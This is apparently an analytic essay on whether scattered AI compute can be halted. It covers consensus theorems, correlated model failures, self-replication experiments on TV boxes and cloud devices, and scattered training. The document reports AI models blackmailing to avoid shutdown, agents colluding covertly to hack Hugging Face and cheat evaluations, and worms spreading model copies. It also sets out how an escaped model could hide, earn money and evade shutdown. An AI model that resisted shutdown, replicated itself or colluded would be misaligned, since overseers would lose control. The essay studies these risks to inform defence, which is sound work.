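### Safety, liveness and the order to halt

Computer scientists distinguish two goals for a system. Safety means that nothing bad ever happens, and liveness means that something good eventually happens. A system that does nothing is perfectly safe in this sense but has no liveness. Gilbert and Lynch, in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*, describe the conflict between safety and liveness as a basic fact about unreliable networks.

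For AI compute, "no training run starts without the group's approval" is a safety property, and "once somebody proposes a halt, the group decides and the chips stop" is a liveness property. Sharing the authority among more parties makes it easier to ensure that nothing starts without approval, but harder to ensure that a halt ever comes.

In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that no deterministic procedure can guarantee that a group ever reaches a decision if messages can take any length of time and one member may stop without warning. This holds even if no member sends false messages and every message eventually arrives. The other members can't tell whether a silent member has stopped or is just slow. If they wait for its vote, they may wait forever, and if they go ahead without it, they may contradict a decision it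 has already acted on.

The proof first shows that the starting votes don't always settle the result. The possible sets of votes can be lined up so that neighbouring sets differ in only one member's vote. Some sets lead to "halt" and others to "run", so somewhere in the line two neighbours have different results. If the member whose vote differs stops at the very beginning, the others can't tell the two sets apart, so in at least one of them the starting votes can't have settled the result. Fischer and colleagues then show that, whenever the result is still open, some order of deliveries delivers the next message and still leaves the result open. This can repeat without end, so the members may never decide.

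Groups can still reach decisions in practice, as Fischer and colleagues point out. Members can flip coins to break a deadlock, which leaves an endless delay possible in theory but with zero probability. They can also wait for the network to recover. Dwork and colleagues give procedures in which loyal members never contradict each other, however unreliable the network is, and always reach a decision once messages have arrived on time for long enough. Ten companies using these procedures could tolerate four silent members or three lying ones.

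So anyone who can keep disrupting the messages can keep delaying the decision. In a takeover from inside, this could be the AI itself, if it runs the network its overseers use to vote.

The CAP theorem, which the computer scientist Eric Brewer proposed in 2000, is about an even simpler task than voting. CAP stands for consistency, availability and partition tolerance. Consistency means that every answer is correct, and availability means that every request gets an answer. A network is partitioned when some of its machines can't reach the others. The theorem is that no service can guarantee both consistency and availability on a network that may become partitioned.

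Suppose that data centres across a country regularly check a shared record, which contains either "run" or "halt". An authority in Virginia changes it to "halt", but a cable breaks and cuts off a data centre in Oregon before it can read the change. The software in Oregon can't detect whether the record still contains "run". It can keep the chips running, which may violate a halt order, or stop them until the cable works again, which may be unnecessary. Engineers can make broken cables rarer, but the software will still have to do one or the other whenever a cable breaks.

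Under both theorems, then, it matters what the chips do when no message comes. If they run until ordered to stop, anyone who can block messages can keep them running. If they run only while they keep receiving permission, a broken cable or a deadlocked vote stops them. Licences that expire unless an authority renews them work the second way, as do Lamport's generals, who retreat if no order arrives. The drawback is that the chips will sometimes stop when nobody wanted them to, which matters a great deal if a hospital depends on them.

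Groups can quickly agree to halt a system when their members know each other and want the same thing. In November 2025, thieves were draining about $128 million from the exchange Balancer and others built on its code. The operators of Berachain, a blockchain that ran one of these exchanges, coordinated to halt the whole network, according to The Block's *Berachain halts network to conduct emergency hard fork* (2025). They had a core team to organise the response, and the theft gave them an obvious reason to stop. The network was still down the next day because a few key companies had yet to update their software, according to The Block's *Berachain distributes hard fork binary to address Balancer V2 exploit* (2025).

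### When every holder has to comply

Suppose a government orders the ten companies to switch off a dangerous model that each can run without the others, and each complies with probability 0.98. The chance that all ten comply is 82%. With a hundred companies, it is 13%.

This is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues note that the same mathematics applies when any one member can block what the group needs to do, as a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can with its veto. Similarly, a single company that honestly believes the model is harmless can keep it running.

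Engineers put copies of data and programs on many machines so that no one failure can stop a service. Lamport and colleagues mention a missile defence system with several computing sites, so that it could survive losing some of them in a nuclear attack. An AI that runs on such a system gets the same protection, including against people who want to turn it off.

Cutting the links between sites might not stop an AI system. Gilbert and Lynch note that the CAP theorem doesn't apply to services whose machines never need to coordinate, such as one that returns the digits of π. A finished model is close to such a service, because each copy can answer questions alone. Cutting the links would interrupt a training run spread over several sites but would leave every copy of a finished model running.

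*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related point that stopping one instance of an AI stops the rest only if they depend on it, and adds that having many parts doesn't by itself make a network uncontrollable. In Long's proposed network, for instance, no machine holds the whole model. Suppose that a hundred people hold the pieces, that each complies with a stop order with probability 0.98, and that the model needs at least five people's machines to run. The shutdown then succeeds 95% of the time, compared with 13% if each person could run the whole model alone. But the more spare copies of each piece the network keeps, the fewer machines the model needs and the closer the success rate gets to 13%.

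Some networks are designed to resist shutdown. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2023), in *Permissionless Consensus*, write that older systems copied data mainly to survive faults, while a blockchain such as Bitcoin does so to ensure that no small group can "turn it off". *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes how people now put AI agents on such networks. An agent can keep its passwords in sealed hardware that not even the person who launched the agent can open. It earns money by trading or selling analysis, and spends it on the computing power it needs to keep running. Sellers of computing power could in principle refuse to serve the agent, but they would first have to recognise it, and the sealed hardware hides what it is doing.

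Shutdown is far easier if the model can't run without the group's continuing approval. Suppose the chips need fresh signatures every day from at least seven of ten companies. Any four companies can then halt everything by withholding their signatures. If each company obeys a stop order with probability 0.98, the chance that fewer than four obey is less than one in a billion. An attacker who wants to use the chips has to subvert seven companies, and the chance of that is about 1 in 12 million. The chance of subverting the four needed to halt everything is higher, at 0.1%. But an unwanted halt is usually a much smaller disaster than an attacker using the chips.

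If running a system requires signatures from a quorum of its ten holders, it can be both harder to seize and easier to stop than a system with one holder. Neither advantage holds if each holder can run the model alone. The number of buildings the chips are in doesn't matter, but the chips must be unable to run without the signatures, even if their owners want to run them.

### What the theorems leave out

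The 3f + 1 bound can be relied on only if someone can be confident that there are no more than f traitors. Counting companies can't provide that confidence if one cause could turn them all into traitors. The same problem affects plans to use the theorem inside AI systems. deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose treating misbehaving AI components like traitorous generals and having the components vote. But if the components are all copies of one model, an input that misleads one may well mislead the rest, making them all traitors at once.

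The theorem also guarantees only that a procedure exists, not that the members will follow it. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) asked 15 honest AI agents to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50 while other agents tried to prevent agreement. With two saboteurs in a group of 17, where the theorem allows for five, the honest agents agreed in zero to eight of ten trials, depending on the settings. The researchers then added a few lines of ordinary software that discarded the two highest and two lowest proposals before each round. They compared results at three settings, and with the filter the agents agreed in all ten trials at each. The saboteurs always pushed towards the extremes and didn't know about the filter, so a subtler saboteur might get past it.

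In a similar experiment, *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) found that a single saboteur was enough to ruin agreement. The group usually failed to settle on any number, rather than settling on a corrupted one, which in the theorems' terms is a loss of liveness, not safety. Both experiments used small models. The best models of late 2026 are far stronger and may follow a procedure more reliably. Still, companies that let AI agents vote for them on a shutdown would be wise to put the voting rule in ordinary software.

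Classical theorems also assume a fixed list of members. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden examine networks without one, where nobody knows who the members are, members can come and go at any time, and one member can pretend to be thousands. Long's network would have all three problems. If members can drop out and messages can also be late by an unknown amount, no procedure can reliably produce agreement even if everyone is honest, because the remaining members can't tell whether most of the others have left or their connections are slow. Bitcoin avoids this by relying on messages to arrive in time and on honest members to have more than half of the computing power. Even then, agreement is overwhelmingly likely rather than certain.

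These networks assign votes by resources instead of by member, since a cheat can invent members but not chips or money. In one common design, members lock up deposits, and the network works as long as dishonest members hold less than a third of the total. If votes followed the ownership of AI compute at the end of 2025, Google and one other large company would together have more than a third, so the network could fail if both were dishonest, however many other members it had.

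Finally, the theorems classify each member as loyal or a traitor without modelling why. Real owners have motives that change. Members of Long's network who kept their machines on because the model earned them money would count as faulty in a shutdown, although they had broken no promise and joined no plot. The money would also be a common cause of refusal, since a model that becomes more profitable does so for all of them at once. If the chance that each holder complies fell from 0.98 to 0.9, the chance that all ten comply would fall from 82% to 35%. With a hundred holders at 0.9, it would be about 3 in 100,000.

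## Evidence on whether separate systems fail together

An attacker who must compromise six of ten holders of AI compute is extremely unlikely to succeed, but only if the holders fail independently. Since the 1980s, researchers have tested whether separately made systems fail independently, first with programs written by different people and more recently with AI models trained by different companies. In nearly every test, the systems failed together far more often than independent systems would.

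### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make aircraft and reactor software safer with N-version programming. Several people write the same program without consulting each other, all the versions run side by side, and the system acts on the majority output. With three versions, a fault in one does no harm unless a second fails on the same input.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that uses radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a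 million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if each had failed independently at its own rate. That excess was about 100 standard deviations, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

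The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so distance didn't prevent them. Several arose because students had the same gaps in their knowledge. For example, three points lie on a line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these angles.

Supporters of the method, led by Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), blamed the way the students had worked. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson quote them as calling the work a small class project with casual programming and inadequate testing. The UCLA group's own experiment used six versions in six languages, and the group found only one identical pair among the 82 faults it removed before acceptance.

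Knight and Leveson replied that two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and that the UCLA group had not reported how often this happened. The UCLA specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ. John Kelly, one of the critics, later took part in a NASA project that tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that failures are independent. Careful work may well leave fewer shared faults, but the critics had no evidence that it makes failures independent.

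Voting still reduced failures. On average, a single program failed on about 700 cases in a million, and a group of three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed on about one in a million.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the entry test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with an expected 115. Among pairs of faulty programs, 65% of those from the same agent failed on exactly the same cases, as did 55% of those from different agents, so changing the agent made little difference. The most common mistake was to use the circle that passes through three points where the specification required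 the smallest circle that contains them. Having the programs vote in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

### AI models that choose the same wrong answer

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so a test of whether they fail independently has to use their mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Stanford University's Helm had 71 models and 14,042 questions, and the leaderboard from the model-sharing company Hugging Face had 349 models and 12,032 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm and 42% on Hugging Face, whereas random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

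Models from the same developer agreed only about 2 percentage points more on Helm and 7 more on Hugging Face. Some of the closest pairs had no obvious connection. For example, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Two holders of AI compute might likewise share something that outsiders don't know about.

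More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for shared developers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. Their measure of similarity is (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement), where expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. It is 0 for independent models and 1 for perfect agreement. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy, compared each model only with models from other developers in its group, and found that similarity rose clearly with accuracy. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, which counts against the explanation that good models agree more because they get only the trickiest questions wrong.

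In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. On the main set of questions, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. If k votes have an average correlation ρ, they are worth k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent votes, so the nine models were worth about 2.2. As k grows, the value approaches 1/ρ, so even a thousand models with a correlation of 0.39 would be worth fewer than three independent votes. The corresponding figures for people were 4.0 to 5.8 across three sets of questions. Some of the models' "errors" may only be readings that most people don't share.

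AI models' forecasting errors are also more alike than people's. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from three developers, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o. If the pattern holds, ten companies' security decisions could become less independent when AI models make them instead of human managers.

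Correlations between pairs of systems may also understate how often all systems fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the problems, while a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems, and any mistakes in the answer key would inflate it.

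In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs written by twelve models on 224 problems. The stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, which seems to contradict the trend Kim and colleagues reported in 2025. But Nogueira and colleagues counted how often programs failed the same test, while Kim and colleagues counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both had failed. Strong models could fail together less often and still agree more when they do. Even in the 2026 tests, voting among five programs brought only 44% of the improvement it would have brought if the programs had failed independently, and 24% when all five came from one model.

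*Response drift across frontier large language models* reports that, across 62 tasks, the deviations of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of only 0.12, while those of a cluster of other models averaged 0.90. So some separately trained models do differ, and it may be possible to identify them in advance. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models construct their answers by checking how well pairs of answers compress together. Groups of five models chosen for variety on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers under majority vote than other equally capable groups.

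### What a correlation does to small risks

A modest correlation matters much more for rare failures than for common ones. If two systems fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their failures have correlation ρ, the chance that both fail is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this formula to pairs of models that check the same claims. With one method of reading the models' judgements, the error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%, and with another method it was slightly higher. The models made so many errors that they would often have been wrong together by chance.

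If an attacker has a 5% chance of subverting each of two companies, the chance of subverting both is 0.25% when the outcomes are independent. With a correlation of 0.26, it is 1.5%, six times as high, and most of the risk comes from whatever the two companies have in common. Nobody knows the real correlation between companies, but even a value that looks low on a chart of test scores would remove much of the protection a second company provides.

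### One faulty update on millions of computers

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its software for detecting hackers. The software runs deep inside Windows, so when the update made it read past the end of a list in memory, the whole computer crashed. Many computers crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines went down, less than 1% of all Windows computers, but they belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters in many countries. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

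Thousands of organisations with separate buildings, managers and budgets failed within the same hour or so because they had bought the same product. Computers running macOS or Linux kept working, so variety protected some owners, but only when the variety was in the component that failed.

The outage was an accident and gave nobody control of the machines, but an attacker can use the same route. In 2020, hackers whom the American government identified as Russian intelligence officers hid a back door in an update from SolarWinds, which makes network-management software. About 18,000 customers downloaded the update. The White House later said the hackers had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

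The CrowdStrike failure also shows how quickly one company can stop machines belonging to thousands of owners. A shared component can therefore make scattered compute easier to shut down or easier to seize, depending on who controls the component.

### What scattered owners would still share

If a government made the largest AI companies sell their chips to a thousand new owners, those owners would still have much in common.

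| Shared component | Why holders share it | A single cause that could reach them all |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designs | Nvidia designs most AI chips | A flaw in the circuits that software cannot fully repair |
| Firmware, the built-in software that starts and manages a chip or server | It comes with the hardware, and the maker approves updates | Someone steals the maker's approval key and sends out a malicious update |
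| Other software | Most AI data centres run Linux and a few popular toolkits | A back door in a package that nearly everybody installs |
| Model weights | Holders download the same open model or use the same company's model | A secret loyalty, which every copy contains |
| Training methods | Developers read the same research and train on much of the same text | A method that teaches models to deceive their testers |

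The number of independent holders depends on the route of attack. A general who has to send troops to ten companies faces ten obstacles, even if all ten use identical servers. A hacker who can send false firmware updates to those servers may face only one, as may a president who can give orders to all ten companies under one law.

Shared weights matter most for takeover from inside. Copies of a misaligned model have the same goals no matter who owns the chips, so spreading them across a thousand owners adds almost no independence. Using several models from different developers would give more protection, though the tests above suggest it would be less than one would expect from the number of models.

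Owners could deliberately buy different chips and run different software. Their engineers would then have more systems to maintain, and each extra supplier would give attackers another way in. Variety, like extra owners, therefore protects mainly against attackers who must compromise most of the owners to succeed.

### Shared mistakes and shared disloyalty

The correlation between models' test errors can't be used as an estimate of the correlation between their betrayals, although similar training could cause both kinds of failure. A model that gets a geometry question wrong usually lacks the knowledge to answer it, while a model that helps with a coup may be able to predict that its owner would object. Two models with quite different weaknesses in mathematics might both obey the same forged order, and two misaligned models might have different goals and obstruct each other.

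Some experiments come closer to testing loyalty. In a post reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic says it gave 16 models from several developers simulated office jobs in which harmful acts would serve the models' goals. In one case, a model learned that an executive planned to shut it down. Models from different developers sometimes resorted to blackmail or helped with corporate espionage, and Anthropic concluded that the risk was not limited to one company's methods. But the scenarios were artificial, and a model that will blackmail someone on its own may not conspire with other models.

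*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) compares twelve models that sent emails in simulated businesses. The average share of misaligned messages was 15% for Anthropic's models, 12% for Google's and 11% for OpenAI's. Differences between versions from the same developer were more than four times as large as differences between developers. Models with similar rates may misbehave in the same situations or in different ones, so these figures don't measure how often they fail together.

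Copies of one model have acted together outside a simulation. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack* that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents coordinated covertly through an improvised message board before breaking into Hugging Face's systems. There were 1,200 agents, according to the headline of SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. Tieman and Markou note that few of the agents involved refused. The case supports the worry about shared weights, but it isn't evidence on whether separate developers' models would cooperate, because all the agents came from one developer.

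Cooperation between AI systems from different developers may be harder to achieve. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that models show regard mainly for others in their own family, but does not establish how far this regard leads to collusion. No published experiment has measured how often AI systems from independent developers would betray their owners on the same occasions.

Even a good experiment of that kind could not confirm very small risks. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli) makes this point about aircraft software, where the acceptable failure rate is so low that no feasible amount of testing can establish independence. A tester needs about three million trials without a joint failure to be 95% confident that one happens less than once in a million trials. Anyone who claims that six of ten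 AI companies will almost never fail together therefore has to show that no single supplier, model or government could cause six of them to fail.

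## Tests of AI systems copying themselves onto scattered hardware

Escape is the threat that scattered hardware affects most directly, because an escaped AI needs only one machine whose owner doesn't notice it. This is true even if six AI companies would never fail together. Several groups have tested whether AI models can copy themselves from machine to machine. In October 2026, two researchers at Anthropic reported how far this copying could go on hardware as cheap as a $55 television box.

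### From separate skills to whole copies

To spread without human help, a model has to find another computer, get into it, copy weights there, install the software that runs them, and repeat the process from the new machine. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, described how AI agents might operate without an owner. They could earn money through, say, online fraud, use it to buy computing power, and spread over many hidden clusters. METR saw no decisive barrier to this, although the models of the time weren't capable enough.

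*RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models for the UK government's AI Security Institute in four areas: getting resources, copying weights out of a developer's systems, copying a model onto new machines, and staying there. No model could do everything. The institute found that models were good at obtaining computing power from companies that sell it, but struggled to copy themselves onto it and keep their access.

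Newer models have surpassed that result. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* covers a May 2026 test that combined hacking with copying. Over 12 months, the success rate for the whole sequence rose from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's best models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's. In other work from 2026, AI agents spread through a cluster of data-centre chips like a computer worm, taking model weights with them.

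The institute was more accurate when it warned that a model might pass the test for every step and still fail to complete the sequence. Small models have since failed in this way.

### Television boxes and emulated devices

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) examines whether a model could spread across household devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. Its three main experiments each cover a different part of the problem.

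The first test was about unfamiliar hardware. An ordinary worm fails on a machine its programmer didn't plan for, but an AI model can read the error messages and try something else. A model with 9 billion weights got inference running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. According to *Claude团队又搞事*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, the hardware ranged from a hobbyist's circuit board to a Mac and a gaming PC, and the model was installing a different model of about its own size.

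Small models got better at the set-up task, without retraining, when each generation left notes for the next. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that the first generation succeeded 45% of the time and later generations as much as 84%, though 华尔街见闻 gives 61% as the low end of the later results. Access to Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, didn't help, because the small model couldn't identify what to ask it when stuck.

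In the second experiment, the researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes with 4 gigabytes of memory each. They divided Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion weights, among the boxes because no single box could hold it. The boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so a thousand words would take nearly an hour. The experiment shows that this hardware can run such a model. It didn't test whether a model could take over the hardware, because the researchers set everything up themselves.

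The third experiment tested the whole cycle. The researchers put a worm on one of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices, behind a firewall, and told it to spread to the others. GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. It was the only open model in the test to complete the cycle. Models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

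### What the researchers made easier

In the third experiment, GLM-5.2 planned the spread but installed copies of a different model, an open one with 8 billion weights. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) explains that GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small for it. This network therefore had a central point, and switching off that server would have stopped the spread. The small copies could have kept running, but models of that size couldn't yet complete the cycle by themselves.

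The devices also had an open connection that required no login. Zhou and Freeman therefore call their result an upper bound on real-world success. They write that nobody has yet built a full rogue replicator.

Some outsiders thought the headline was overstated. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux, pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the worm, and that they had told it to spread and left the machines open to attack. He wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still failed to support the headline. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and the technology news site The Register made similar objections. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, took the study as a reminder to watch for when models become capable enough.

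Kurtzer's complaint about the open machines is fair, as is the one about the headline if "self-replicating" means that a model copies itself. The complaint about instructions matters less, because the experiment tested whether a model can spread, not whether it would choose to, and a criminal could give the same instruction. There is also more evidence from elsewhere for breaking in than for any other step, since OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 without anyone asking them to. But a model that can break into one company when it has a data centre's worth of computing power may not be able to do so from a TV box.

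A self-copying model could spread like a worm even with a success rate that would look poor on a test. Suppose a model completes the cycle in only one attempt out of five. If each copy tries ten machines before somebody removes it, it leaves two new copies on average, and the population doubles with each generation. The failed attempts do, however, give defenders more chances to notice.

### The forecast for small models

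Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026, and think small replicators that carry their own weights may be possible soon after. They call this a rough estimate, and it assumes that small open models will keep improving at their past rate.

Even if the prediction turns out to be right, small models will have matched GLM-5.2 only on a test with unlocked machines. They would also need somewhere to run while they did the work. Most of the models Zhou and Freeman call small are too big for one TV box, so a model copying itself would have to control a group of boxes before it could run at all, or start from a more powerful computer.

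Models that fit on one cheap device are much weaker. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, put a model with 1 billion weights on a home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory and gave it a list of three devices to control. The model correctly turned "about a third" into 33, but then tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and didn't exist. This was one evening's trial of an older model, but a model that made such mistakes while copying itself would probably not spread far.

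### How a model's size limits where it can hide

Models with more weights need more memory, so fewer machines can run them. The table assumes that each weight is compressed to four bits, which is common. A running model also needs some memory beyond what its weights take up.

| Weights in the model | Memory for the weights | Hardware that could run one copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.5 gigabytes | One TV box |
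| 9 billion | 4.5 gigabytes | An ordinary laptop |
| 26 billion | 13 gigabytes | A good gaming PC, or 15 TV boxes |
| 5 trillion | 2,500 gigabytes | At least 32 H100 chips |

The last row is included because, according to Nolan, some frontier models may have more than 5 trillion weights. At the 2022 price, 32 H100s would cost over a million dollars. Satellites would not detect them, but whoever pays the electricity bill would probably notice the increase.

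In principle, a network of TV boxes could hold a model of this size too. If each box held as many weights as in the experiment, one copy would need almost 2,900 boxes. If each were switched off 5% of the time, about 140 would be missing at any moment, so the network would need many spares. Without spares, even the group of 15 would have every box on only 46% of the time, assuming that people switch off their boxes independently.

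Size also makes a model harder to move. A connection that uploads 100 megabits a second would need 22 hours to send one of the top open models, which Barnett puts at about a terabyte, but only about six minutes to send the 9-billion-weight model in the table. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a forum post from 2026, gives the size of weight files as one reason it is hard for models to copy themselves out of a laboratory. The post is about an agent that instead copies only the instructions and memories that shape its behaviour, and runs on whatever model it can reach. Such an agent could move almost instantly, but if a company owns the model, it can cut the agent off.

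Open models don't have to escape. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, for example, remove its safety controls and run it without a commercial provider, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). A worm could likewise download its model's weights from a public site instead of carrying them, and could switch to a better model of the right size whenever somebody published one, without any training.

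### What a replicator on slow hardware could do

Zhou and Freeman estimated how large a replicator could become by using the example of Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of machines that criminals control without the owners' knowledge). At its peak, Kimwolf had more than 2 million devices, many of them cheap TV boxes. If every 15 devices ran one copy of the 26-billion-weight model, there would be about 133,000 copies. At the speed in the experiment, they would together produce 52,000 tokens a second. 华尔街见闻 reports a higher estimate from the study, 80,000 tokens a second, which it says equals the output of 40 H100s.

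Forty chips are too few to train a rival to the leading models. OpenAI had more than 40,000 times as many at the end of 2025, and even Barnett's lower figure for training a frontier model is 250 times as many. A replicator of this kind would have to rely on notes and downloads to improve.

The network could do many short tasks at once, but it would be very slow at long tasks in which each step depends on the last. Each copy could write about 25,000 words a day, so the whole network could send some 11 million 300-word scam messages a day if it did nothing else. An agent that needs to produce 100,000 tokens to solve a problem would take three days on 15 boxes, and longer if the boxes were in different homes and had to exchange data over the internet.

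This slowness is probably one reason Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to take days to double. If it doubled every three days, a worm that started on one device would be on about a thousand after a month and 2 million after nine weeks. Defenders would therefore have several weeks to respond while the worm was still small, if somebody noticed it.

Defenders would also have ways to fight it. Network operators can look for unusual traffic, such as a TV box suddenly sending gigabytes of data. If defenders clean up infected devices so quickly that each infects fewer than one other on average, the worm dies out. Britain's ban on weak default passwords for new household devices should help, although it doesn't protect old boxes that their makers no longer update. The quickest way to take down a botnet is to seize the servers that give it orders, but a full replicator would have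 no such servers. Anthropic advises making systems harder to infect but also preparing for replicators that are "here to stay", according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

### Why the number of chip owners still matters

Keeping AI chips in a few large data centres does nothing to stop a model that runs on TV boxes. Millions of homes already have these devices, and no plan for controlling AI compute covers them. The security of household devices and the choice of which models developers publish matter much more for stopping small models that copy themselves.

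Concentrating compute could still limit how capable an escaped AI becomes. By the study's estimate, one H100 does the work of 50,000 TV boxes, so a replicator gains far more from a few AI chips than from thousands of TV boxes. Zhou and Freeman call data-centre chips a clear, high-value target for this reason.

Suppose a government arranges for 100,000 H100s to be sold in lots of 100 to a thousand buyers, and 1% of the buyers would fail to notice an escaped model on their chips. Ten owners would then be hosting it, on a thousand chips in all. That is 25 times the computing power of the 2-million-device network, and enough to run about 30 copies of a model with 5 trillion weights. If one company kept all 100,000 chips and also had a 1% chance of missing the model, the expected loss would be the same thousand chips. But there would be a 99% chance of losing none, whereas with a thousand owners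 the model would almost certainly run undetected somewhere. The worst case is worse with a single company because the model could take over all 100,000 chips, though everyone would know which building to switch off.

This comparison assumes that small owners are as watchful as large ones. They may well be less watchful, because a business with 100 chips can't afford many security staff. But it might notice sooner if somebody else's work were using a third of its chips, while work using a few dozen chips among 100,000 could look like an ordinary job.

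Only dispersal of ownership has this effect. If one company spread its chips over a thousand sites but monitored them all the same way, an intruder would face the same defences everywhere. Spreading chips across more jurisdictions would make an escaped model harder to remove, since a court in one country can't order a search in another. Under Barnett's rental plan, a company could cut off an escaped model that was renting from it, if it could tell the model from its other customers.

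Concentrating compute protects against any particular ability only temporarily. GLM-5.2 was new in June 2026, so if the forecast is right, models small enough for a gaming PC will match it at copying themselves about half a year later. Large models will also have improved by then. As long as people who want to stop a replicator control the big clusters, they can use models with nearly 200 times as many weights as the one on the 15 boxes and run them thousands of times faster than a TV box could.

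## Measurements of AI training across scattered hardware

Someone must train a model before it can spread across TV boxes, and so far the most capable models have been trained on large clusters. If scattered machines could train such models, a reckless developer would no longer need a building that inspectors can find. Engineers have measured how well scattered training works, both for companies that link their own data centres and for strangers who pool their chips over the internet. The companies are far ahead, mainly because they have far more chips.

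### Why training normally needs fast links

In ordinary training, the copies of a model exchange their corrections after every step, and none can continue until the exchange is finished. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a report from Long's company Pluralis, puts link speeds at hundreds of gigabytes a second inside one server and tens of gigabytes a second between servers in the same building. A typical home connection uploads 60 megabits (less than a hundredth of a gigabyte) a second, according to Epoch AI.

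Epoch AI works out what this would mean for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. The correction to each weight takes 32 bits, and each machine has to send its own corrections and receive the pooled ones. One exchange therefore takes:

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

Training needs about 235,000 exchanges, so it would take about 5,000 years.

Because the chips work in step, one faulty chip can also hold up all the others. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. That was in a purpose-built cluster with staff on hand, and volunteers' computers drop out much more often.

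### Training apart and averaging the changes

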